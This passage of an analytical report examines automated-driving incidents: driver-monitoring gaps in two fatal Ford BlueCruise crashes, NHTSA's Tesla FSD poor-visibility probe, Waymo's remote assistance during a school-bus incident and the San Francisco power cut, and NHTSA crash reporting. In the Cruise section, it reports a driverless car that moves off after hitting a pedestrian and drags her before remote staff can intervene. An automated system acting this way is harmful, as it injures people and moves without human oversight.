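| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver had been following directions to a charging station. The software classified him as attentive throughout these five seconds, with medium to high confidence. Under the same rule, a driver could look at a screen for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely without an alert. That driver would watch the road 4% of the time and, at 75 mph, travel about 160 metres between glances.

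People are likely to miss an unexpected hazard in a glance this short. In an experiment cited by the NTSB (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022), people watched brief clips of road scenes and missed 57% of the hazards when only 1% of the clips contained one. The Board also cites Horrey and Wickens (2007), who had drivers in a simulator look at a display inside the car. As soon as the drivers looked up, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds from collision. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond and had no collisions. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds and collided more often.

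Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, already requires stricter monitoring for its top ratings. The car must warn a driver who looks away from the road for three seconds, or whose shorter glances away add up to ten seconds within any 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets the ten-second count. The NTSB asked Ford to add similar warnings about accumulated glances, and asked NHTSA to require them of all carmakers.

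It is less clear that such warnings would have prevented the San Antonio crash. The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, based on the two alerts he received and the final recording. But the earlier alert came 29 seconds before impact and followed at least five seconds of looking away, so most of that glance falls outside the 30-second window. The recorded glances within the window total 10 to 13 seconds. That still reaches the European limit, and a three-second rule would have produced each alert at least two seconds sooner. He might have received a further warning just before the crash, depending on whether he looked at the road for two full seconds after the last alert, but the published data do not cover that interval.

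He had also received two alerts in half a minute and gone back to the screen after each. Another chime might have had the same brief effect. Ending hands-free driving after repeated alerts would be harder to ignore than another chime, though the NTSB did not specifically recommend it.

### A phone in the line of sight

In the Philadelphia crash, the monitoring data recorded the driver's eyes on the windscreen for all of the last five seconds before impact. But the camera had saved a single photograph, taken two seconds before impact, that showed her forearms resting on the wheel and, at the top of the picture, her left hand around a dark object with a straight lower edge.

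The NTSB suspected that the driver had been looking at a phone, and tested this in November 2024 at a Ford facility in Michigan. Investigators sat a man in a parked Mach-E and matched his position to the photograph as closely as they could. They asked him to look at markers on and below the windscreen and at a phone held above the steering wheel, and checked how the software classified his gaze. When he looked at the top of the wheel with no phone there, the system correctly classified his gaze as on the instruments. When he looked at the phone, held upright or sideways, it classified him as looking at the road.

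The camera pointed at the driver's face from the steering column, so it could not capture anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The software could only use the direction of the driver's eyes, and because the phone was in the same direction as the road, it could not tell which one the driver was looking at.

The test was small, with one man in a parked car, and he was three inches taller than the driver. It shows that the system could make this mistake, but not that the driver was looking at a phone. Investigators never gained access to hers. Phone records included a five-second call nine minutes before the crash but no call or text at the time of it. She had also been drinking, and the NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal standard of 0.08. She might have been looking straight at the stopped car and failed to act, as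 28% of the drivers in Volvo's track experiment did while sober. The NTSB called phone use "likely", which seems right.

Euro NCAP's standard includes detecting a phone held at the upper left or right of the wheel. A driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else would be harder to detect, even with a camera that could recognise every phone.

### The two probable causes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond to the stationary Honda because the driver was distracted, likely by the navigation system. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation and disengagement from driving. The contributing factors were the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, which may have been because its driver had been drinking.

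In Philadelphia, the probable cause was again the driver's failure to respond. The Board attributed this to alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction, likely by a phone. It said the distraction stemmed from her overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. It listed her speed, about 27 mph over the limit, as a contributing factor, along with Ford's poor integration of its speed-limiting feature with BlueCruise, which allowed the car to go that fast through roadworks.

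Ford's speed-limiting feature reads road signs and map data, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. Even with it on, they could set the car to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. The NTSB inferred that the feature was off in Philadelphia because the car was going 72 mph and the feature would have capped it at 65. This assumes the camera read the 45 mph signs. The car's map still listed the old limit of 55, which would have allowed 75. Ford did not record whether the feature was on, so this remains uncertain, but its design allowed 72 mph either way.

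Both probable cause statements list the driver first, and neither mentions driver monitoring, which takes up much of the report. Yet the Board addressed all its recommendations to Ford and the federal government. Reading only the probable causes would therefore give a misleading idea of what the investigators thought needed fixing.

### How people use these systems every day

Studies of ordinary driving suggest that the drivers in the two fatal crashes were not unusually careless. The NTSB cites Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), who recorded people using partial automation that required hands on the wheel. On average, the car warned them to put their hands back every 3.2 miles, or roughly every three minutes at 65 mph. This shows that drivers routinely went beyond what the manual allowed and waited for a warning before complying. The figure does not apply to hands-free BlueCruise, and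 a driver with both hands off the wheel may still be watching the road.

Drivers' beliefs about their cars also vary by manufacturer. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed owners of systems from three makers, all of which required constant supervision. The share of owners who were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the maker.

Better automation can make drivers less attentive. According to a 2025 field trial by Reagan and colleagues, drivers did considerably more tasks unrelated to driving with a later system than with an earlier one from the same company, because the later one steered for longer without interruption. Bainbridge would have expected this, since people have little reason to watch a system that seldom needs help.

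Some carmakers have tried to keep drivers involved in the steering instead of monitoring their eyes. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) report that drivers stay more engaged if the car holds its lane a little less precisely and lets them nudge the wheel without switching the system off. BlueCruise allowed such nudges, but neither driver was steering at the time of the crash. The approach can only work when drivers have their hands on the wheel, which rules out the hands-free driving that BlueCruise's buyers were paying for.

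### When the cameras lose sight of the road

These remedies all aim to keep the driver ready, but another approach is for the car to detect conditions it cannot handle and warn the driver in time. NHTSA has been investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which still requires constant supervision, can do this in fog, dust and glare.

In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also introduced a *degradation detection system*, software intended to recognise when the camera images are unreliable and alert the driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. It closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026 and moved to an engineering analysis. The evaluation took 17 months, about twice the agency's target.

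By then, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

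Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it. Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents had it been installed, which leaves open whether it would have prevented any of them. NHTSA said in March that it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

The investigation then turned to the handover itself. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for four intervals:

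- from when something first obscures the view to when the software recognises the problem
- from that recognition to the decision to stay on or disengage
- from first detection to any alert
- from the alert to the moment the system disengages

The last interval is close to a time budget, though the danger may arrive before the system disengages. Together, the intervals would show whether warnings come late because the software is slow to recognise fog or because Tesla programmed it to delay them.

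NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed its chime, and requested any testing behind the decision. The takeover experiments suggest the change was for the worse, because sound or vibration sped up responses. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as drivers learning to ignore an alarm that sounded too often.

Other questions are about what Tesla has told drivers. The letter quotes a post in which Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a claim that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believed that would see no reason to take over in fog.

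NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to answer its questions. It does not appear to have closed the investigation or obtained a recall since then. NHTSA aims to complete an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would end this stage in September 2027. A recall could cover about 3.2 million vehicles, according to the Associated Press article *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

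### The override in Katy

The Associated Press article is mainly about the crash in Katy, Texas, in which the driver overrode FSD by flooring the accelerator on a residential street and hit a house. The driver had told police that the self-driving software was on, so the obvious suspicion was that FSD had driven into the house or given up control without warning. Within a month, vehicle data led the NTSB to a different account.

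The driver's statement could have been sincere, because a system can be switched on without controlling the speed. For the same reason, "the automation was engaged" is a poor summary of any crash. In the two Ford crashes, the recordings showed that BlueCruise was controlling both speed and steering and that nobody had touched the pedals. In Katy, the pedal data indicated that the driver had pressed the accelerator, but not why, and the Board's preliminary report did not give a probable cause.

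The Katy crash also shows the limits of driver monitoring, which is meant to ensure that a person can take over. The driver did take over, and made things much worse. Software could block full acceleration towards a house, but it would then be overruling the driver, as MCAS overruled the pilots of the 737 MAX.

### Which failure came first

The cases can now be sorted by whether the car gave a warning and what state the driver was in.

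| Crash | Warning of the danger | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| Williston | None | Almost no detectable force on the wheel |
| Tempe | 0.2 seconds before impact | Looking at a phone on and off |
| San Antonio | None | Looking mainly at the navigation screen |
| Philadelphia | Requested within the last 0.2 seconds | Drunk, and probably looking at a phone |
| Nine Tesla crashes in poor visibility | None, or immediately before impact | Not described in NHTSA's summary |
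| Katy | No handover involved | Pressing the accelerator |

In the four NTSB cases above, the driver was not ready to take over and the warning was missing or useless. Investigators cannot rerun those crashes with an attentive driver or a timely warning, so the cases alone do not show which would have mattered more.

In the takeover experiments, most participants responded within a few seconds even when they were busy with something else. The San Antonio driver had looked back at the road after two alerts in the previous half-minute. If the car had warned him about the Honda seven seconds in advance, he would probably have looked up in time to brake or steer. It is much less certain that the Philadelphia driver would have reacted in time, given how much she had drunk.

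Carmakers could reply that they never promised a warning with partial automation, and that no car can alert the driver to something it has not detected. That is a fair description of the design, and it explains why the NTSB puts so much weight on keeping drivers attentive. But it also means that the design depends entirely on the driver in the situations its sensors handle worst. Better driver monitoring reduces that risk but does not remove it. Earlier and more reliable detection would protect both distracted and attentive drivers, so it deserves at least as much effort as monitoring.

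### What crash files leave out

Crash investigations leave out drivers who notice a stopped car, switch BlueCruise off and steer round it, so case reports cannot show how often handovers succeed. Wang and Zhou's recordings of more than 16,000 takeovers on real roads suggest that successful takeovers are routine, but combining those recordings with a handful of fatal crashes would not give a failure rate.

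For the same reason, crash files cannot show how dangerous inattention is. Let *a* be the share of crashes in which the driver was looking away, and *b* the share of ordinary driving time that people spend looking away while using the system. The crash risk when looking away, relative to the risk when watching the road, is

$$\frac{a/(1-a)}{b/(1-b)}$$

Suppose drivers were looking away in 90% of crashes. If they look away for 10% of ordinary driving, looking away makes a crash 81 times as likely. If they look away for half of ordinary driving, it makes a crash 9 times as likely, and if they look away for 90%, it makes no difference. Investigators can use crash files to estimate how often drivers were looking away in crashes, but they need studies of everyday driving, such as those the NTSB cites, to learn how often drivers look away the rest of the time.

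Crash investigations also cannot settle whether partial automation prevents more crashes than it causes. For that question, the NTSB relies on Cicchino (2024), which studied vehicles from two manufacturers. It found that vehicles with partial automation crashed no less often than similar ones that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking.

Some crash records are also withheld from the public. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two collisions in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. The cars might have stopped because of a fault, because their drivers had not responded to alerts, or for some other reason, but Tesla redacted the explanation from the public reports. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported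 the same obstacle in redacted federal records. Without the timing of alerts and driver inputs, nobody outside the company and the regulator can say whether these were failed handovers.

In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for some of the missing figures: monthly mileage in each driving mode, and counts of how often the visibility software was right, missed a problem or raised a false alarm. Those counts would help show whether the nine crashes were rare misses or typical behaviour in fog. To find out how often drivers cope after a warning, the agency would also need records of what they did after warnings that did not end in a crash.

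## Incidents with driverless cars: safe stops and remote human help

When a Level 4 car reaches its limits, it stops, sends a request for advice to a person elsewhere, or does both. Investigators therefore examine where and how the car stopped, what request it sent, and what reply it received, rather than whether a driver was paying attention.

### How remote assistance works

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff help driverless vehicles. Interiano (2026) replied for the trucking company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. A truck may request help, for example at an unusual road closure, and it follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody replies, it should make a safe stop by itself, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

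According to Motional's reply to the senator, a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, for example, stops and sends an agent information about the scene and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked area. The car then checks its surroundings again and stays where it is if something is in the way. If the agent cannot solve the problem, Motional may send someone out to the car.

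A car can also keep driving while it waits for remote help. Waymo (2024), Alphabet's driverless taxi company, compares this to phoning a friend. The software keeps making decisions after asking for help, and it usually resolves the question before anyone answers. Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether the cabin is clean, while others are for a path around an obstacle.

Remote driving is a different job from remote assistance. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, the engineer Phil Koopman summarises an industry guide in which a remote driver drives the vehicle from elsewhere, perhaps with a steering wheel and pedals.

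Delay matters much more when a person is driving a car remotely than when they are advising one that has stopped. At 35 mph, a car covers 15.6 metres a second. If pictures take 150 milliseconds to reach the remote driver and commands take as long to return, the car travels 4.7 metres before the commands take effect, even if the driver reacts instantly. With 250 milliseconds each way, it travels 7.8 metres. Motional rejects remote driving because it would need a connection with no delay or interruptions. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide do use it.

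Tesla said in its reply that remote staff can change a car's path and, as a last resort, drive it from a standstill at up to 10 mph. This lets them move a stranded car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

### A safe stop that injured a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped. Then it set off again to find a safer place to stop and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), causing serious injuries. The Nissan driver fled.

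Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the car had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan accurately before the collision, but then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because it kept the car from recognising that it was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move across.

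According to Luu's notes on the company's inquiry, the car reached 7.7 mph, and its program allowed it to move up to 100 feet. It stopped after 20 feet because one wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's leg, and the software misclassified the difference in wheel speeds as a failed sensor.

Remote staff had little chance to stop the car from moving. Cruise's chief operating officer wrote in an internal message that the car moved before the remote connection was made, and one remote agent later recalled seeing the car already pulling over. A person who could see the pedestrian under the car would surely have told it to stay still, but it moved without waiting for human instructions.

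The Cruise crash shows why designers cannot treat the expected loss from a safe stop as fixed. Leaving the traffic lane is normally safer than stopping in it, but not if someone is under the car, and just after a collision the software may be badly wrong about what is around the car.

According to the NTSB, a Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 stopped in its lane almost at once, a remote agent called 911, and the agent later directed the car to the kerb. This was a better order of events, but also an easier case, because the child had walked to the kerb and had minor injuries. Waymo told Markey in its letter that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision whether or not an agent has confirmed it. It didn't explain how a car would establish that nobody was underneath.

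### What Cruise left out of its briefings

Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with regulators. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents.

The first videos the car sent did not show the dragging. A 45-second video that showed it was ready at 2:14 a.m. the next day, but staff got no notification for more than four hours. In the meantime, an engineer worked out from the remote-assistance data that the car had moved after the collision and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met with officials that day.

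In those meetings, Cruise staff played, or tried to play, the full video to the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Connection problems probably obscured the video in all three meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and to answer questions afterwards. That afternoon, the city's transport, police and fire officials saw the video without interruptions, noticed the dragging and asked about it.

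Cruise omitted the dragging from its one-day report to NHTSA. Its ten-day report left it out too, because nobody had told the paralegal who filed that report to add it. A bad connection cannot explain these omissions from written reports. Cruise also did not correct its press statement. It first described the dragging in its 30-day report on 2 November, nine days after the DMV had suspended its driverless permit. It recalled the software in 950 cars on the same day as the 30-day report.

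Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to government, and a fixation on correcting news reports that the Cruise car, not the Nissan, had caused the crash. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover the parent company's internal discussions. The firm also interviewed no regulators. Its account of the omissions is credible because it is so damaging to a client, but its conclusion about intent deserves more caution.

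### A wrong answer in Austin

Just before 8 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop-sign arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo then sent a remote agent the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the arms still out. The car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

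This sequence comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). As of September 2026, the Board had not published a probable cause. At its usual pace, the Board would publish the final report in 2027 or early 2028.

Investigators have not yet explained why the agent was wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven companies' replies, raises the possibility that the agent had no US driving licence or that a slow connection delivered an outdated picture. Neither seems very likely to be the main reason. The five human drivers who passed the same bus did so even though they presumably had licences. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres, which is too short to matter when the bus is standing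 still. It would be more useful to know what the agent could see and how long they looked.

It is also unclear why the car accepted the answer. All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible for a suggested path, because the car can check the path against its own sensor data. Waymo has published a video of a car delaying a suggested route until a cyclist had gone by. But a car sends a factual question when its software can't determine the answer with confidence. If the software then treats the reply as final, no further check will catch a wrong answer.

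In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, even if the car stays "in charge". The Austin incident supports that view, because the agent never touched the controls, yet a single word from them led the car to abandon a correct stop.

A car could instead treat the answer as one more piece of evidence. Suppose its cameras make it 90% sure that the bus signals are active, and agents get 98% of such questions right. Both figures are invented. If the agent answers "No", the probability that the signals are active is

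$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.02}{0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.10 \times 0.98} \approx 0.16$$

Even after a very reliable agent says the bus is not loading children, the chance that it is loading them is still about one in six, so the car should stay where it is and perhaps ask someone else. If the car had been only 50% sure beforehand that the bus was loading, the same answer would have brought the probability down to 2%. The calculation assumes that the car and the agent make mistakes independently, which is optimistic because the agent looks through the car's own cameras.

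An agent who wrongly answers "No" may cause the car to hit a child, while one who wrongly answers "Yes" only makes it wait a little longer. It would therefore make sense to require more evidence before the car drives past a stopped school bus than before it stays put. Nobody has yet published the Austin car's confidence level when it requested help.

### Different causes for the same violation

Waymo's cars had passed school buses before, for a different reason. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the problem to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' behaviour. Some cars stopped for a bus, then calculated that they were blocking it and moved off to make room. Making room for a bus is sensible on most roads, but these cars moved when the rule that protects children required them to stay stopped.

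Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025. A week later, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA's Tanya Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times, as the Austin school district had requested after documenting 19 violations. Koopman reports in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo refused the district's request.

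The correction addressed the car's reasoning about blocked buses, so it could not protect against an agent's wrong answer two months later. The NTSB has since added another Austin incident, on 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026 (International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026). It covers 2,895 cars and will assess whether the recall worked. Most of the violations came after Waymo finished installing the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and police can issue a citation only if someone records the violation.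 Austin's school buses have cameras for this purpose, but buses in many other districts do not.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. That is about half of the 3,000 cars Waymo had nationwide two months later, so the figure may count some cars more than once.

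People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and firefighters or other emergency workers moved at least two of them. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The cars are designed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports more than 7,000 such crossings that day. But sometimes a car requested that a remote agent confirm its assessment of the situation, a check Waymo had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was small. With so many lights out at once, the requests arrived faster than agents could answer them, and cars waited in streets that were already congested. Waymo eventually suspended the service and instructed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in groups.

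Before Waymo published this explanation, Smith had suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that an overloaded queue was one of several possible causes. He also noticed that some of the stalled cars were blocking others. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may help a car that still cannot move because the car blocking it is later in the queue.

### How the queue grows

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). If all 70 were free and each request took 30 seconds, they could clear 140 requests a minute.

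Now suppose 1,500 cars each ask one question, spread evenly over five minutes. The agents clear 700 in that time, which leaves 800 cars waiting. The last of them waits another 800/140 minutes, or nearly six. In general, if *N* cars ask over *T* minutes and agents clear *c* requests a minute, the number still waiting at the end and the last car's remaining wait are

$$N - cT \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{N}{c} - T$$

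as long as requests arrive faster than agents can clear them. The result depends heavily on the assumed handling time:

| Time per request | Cleared per minute | Still waiting after 5 minutes | Further wait for the last car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 280 | 100 | 21 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 140 | 800 | 5 minutes 43 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 70 | 1,150 | 16 minutes 26 seconds |

Waymo says only that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. In a power cut, an agent looking at a dark, crowded junction may well need longer than usual. The example also overstates how many agents are available, because the 70 agents serve every city, some of them handle collisions and calls from the police, and each can take only the kinds of request they have qualified for.

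The cars would also request help more than once. At 140 answers a minute, the agents can keep up with 1,500 cars only if each car sends no more than one request every 11 minutes. A car crossing a district without traffic lights could easily send requests more often, and the queue would then grow until someone took cars off the road.

The same staff would be more than enough on an ordinary day. Suppose each of 3,000 cars has a 1% chance of asking for help in any 30-second period, and the cars' problems are unrelated. On average, 30 cars would ask in each period, with a standard deviation of about 5.4, so the number would almost never reach 70. But in a power cut the problems are related, because hundreds of cars have the same reason to ask at once. A company that planned its staffing from ordinary days would see no sign of this in its data.

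The same event also makes waiting more harmful. In San Francisco, the power cut both lengthened the queue and filled the streets that ambulances and fire engines needed. A failure with a common cause can therefore use up the available human help when the cars and the city need it most.

Hiring more agents is expensive. To keep up with the 1,500 requests in the example, Waymo would need 150 agents, more than twice as many as it had, and most of them would have little to do on other days. Zoox, another driverless taxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and makes fewer cars available when they are stretched. This limits new demand, but cars already in traffic still need somewhere safe to stop.

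When a power outage affects many cars, one person who knows about it could in principle send that information to every car in the district, so that each car doesn't have to send its own request. Waymo has moved in this direction by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. It also told city supervisors that it now sorts problems by priority. Fewer requests should shorten the queues, but they also give agents fewer chances to catch a car's mistake. Before dropping these checks, Waymo needs to know how often agents were correcting the cars.

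### Where the cars wait

A six-minute wait is a nuisance at the kerb but can hold up an ambulance in the middle of a junction. Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, so that a company cannot call a car safe just because it has stopped. He thinks a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs at Level 3, because it depends on a person to complete the task.

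This is a good test of whether the remote agent is a helper or the real fallback. A car can wait for advice if it can reach the kerb alone. Otherwise it needs an answer within a time limit, just as a Level 3 car needs its driver to respond within one. Cruise's pull-over shows that moving to the kerb has its own risks, but these are greatest after a collision, and most of the cars in San Francisco had not hit anyone.

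The 40-minute ambulance delay is far longer than any wait in the table, so the queue alone probably does not explain it. Cars blocking one another and slow communication with the city likely contributed. City officials told the supervisors that Waymo took almost an hour to respond in one case. The company did not disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic, so outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed.

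Remote advice could not have fixed the causes of two later incidents. During the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, several cars could not get through streets flooded by a storm, and Waymo again paused its service in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A car with a flat battery needs a recovery crew, and crews, like remote agents, can run short in a citywide emergency.

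Police officers directed traffic at some junctions during the power cut. Eleven months later, Waymo recalled its software, partly because of problems at manually controlled junctions, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. California and Texas have meanwhile introduced new rules for driverless fleets.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Markey's office published its findings based on the seven replies and some follow-up correspondence. The replies vary in detail. The delays below are one-way transmission times.

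| Company | Where the agents work | Typical delay (milliseconds) | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140; 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
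| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst | No |

Waymo was the only company with agents abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not a US one. The senator's office considers this dangerous because road rules differ. Waymo replies that it trains these agents in US road rules and only staff in the United States handle the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions. The concern is reasonable, since the right answer to a question about a school bus depends partly on local law. But an agent in Michigan gave the known wrong answer in Austin, so keeping every agent in the United States would not have prevented it.

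The office also worries about transmission delay, citing research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay is dangerous for remote assistance. If an agent takes ten seconds to answer, the extra 100 milliseconds each way between Waymo's US and Philippine centres add about 2% to the response time, whereas a shortage of agents added nearly six minutes in the queue example.

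Markey had asked for the average and worst-case time between a car's request and a person starting to deal with it. In a power cut, that is the most important figure, but the companies mostly gave transmission times instead. Waymo came closest to a direct reply with a "matter of seconds", but that was an average. None of the seven letters gave the longest wait.

All seven also declined to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo and several others called this commercially confidential, and May Mobility added that the figures could mislead because companies count sessions differently. Motional did say that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and that the share has since fallen to about 6%. The drop suggests that its cars have become much better at getting round these obstacles, but it doesn't show whether they ask for help less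 often overall.

Waymo's main defence is that its agents advise the cars but do not control them. Agents respond to a car's requests for help instead of watching it, and after each response they return to a pool to help another vehicle. The staffing figures support this description of ordinary driving, since 70 agents for 3,000 cars is about 43 cars per agent, far too many to supervise continuously. An independent auditor, TÜV SÜD, also found that the company's practices matched the industry's definition of remote assistance.

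But the distinction between advice and control proves less than Waymo suggests. Slow connections are unlikely to cause a crash, because the car does its own steering and braking. Wrong advice could still cause harm, though, and the cars may be unable to manage without advice. Waymo argues that the number of requests is unimportant because its cars resolve most of them before an agent answers. That would be a reason to publish both the number of requests made and the number of answers used, since the second would show how much the cars depend on people.

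The quality of the agents' answers is just as hard to judge from outside. No company gave Markey an error rate, which an investigator would need to tell whether the wrong answer in Austin was rare or common. Waymo checks its agents for accuracy and speed, and immediately suspends an agent's certification after a mistake until the agent has retrained. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. The shorter shifts seem prudent, because accuracy can fall within hours, as it did among the radiologists reading mammograms.

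## What incident reports and databases can count

The companies that would not tell Senator Markey how often their vehicles request assistance must still report many of their crashes to NHTSA. Makers of medical devices report failures to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and several public databases collect news reports of all kinds of AI incidents. These sources cover thousands of incidents, far more than the NTSB could investigate. But the number of reports about a system depends on how much people use it and how well its maker notices failures, as well as how safe it is.

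### What companies must report to NHTSA

NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order in 2021, and the current version took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to 106 named manufacturers and operators, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). Drivers have no duty to report anything. A named company must report a crash on a US public road if the automation was on during the crash or at any point in the 30 seconds before it, and if the crash was serious enough:

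| Most serious result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Within 5 days |
| Other property damage | No report | By the 15th of the next month, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

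The deadlines run from the day the company receives notice of the crash. Notice can come from the car's own data, a lawsuit, a news story or a customer's unproven allegation. NHTSA keeps the 30-second window partly to allow for the time a handover takes, so a crash can appear in the data even if a person was driving at the moment of impact.

According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the published data include the vehicle's make and model, the month of the crash, the type of road, what the vehicle hit and a written description. A company may ask NHTSA to withhold three things that anyone studying a failed handover would want: the description, the software version, and whether the system was operating in the conditions it was designed for. A company that learns something new must send an update, but it doesn't have to look for more information.

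Changes to the reporting thresholds also affect the totals. Before June 2025, a Level 2 crash was reportable if a vehicle was towed. NHTSA has dropped that criterion but still expects an average of 3,704 Level 2 crash reports a year over the next three years, compared with a total of about 2,900 in the first four and a half years, based on the NTSB's figures. Growing use of these systems may explain the increase, but this cannot be confirmed from the reports because companies do not have to state how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive.

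### Two fleets

Suppose two companies run fleets with partial automation. All the figures are invented.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven with the system on | 500 million miles | 50 million miles |
| Crashes serious enough to report | 200 | 40 |
| Share of those crashes the company learns about | 95% | 25% |
| Reports filed | 190 | 10 |
| Reports per million miles | 0.38 | 0.20 |
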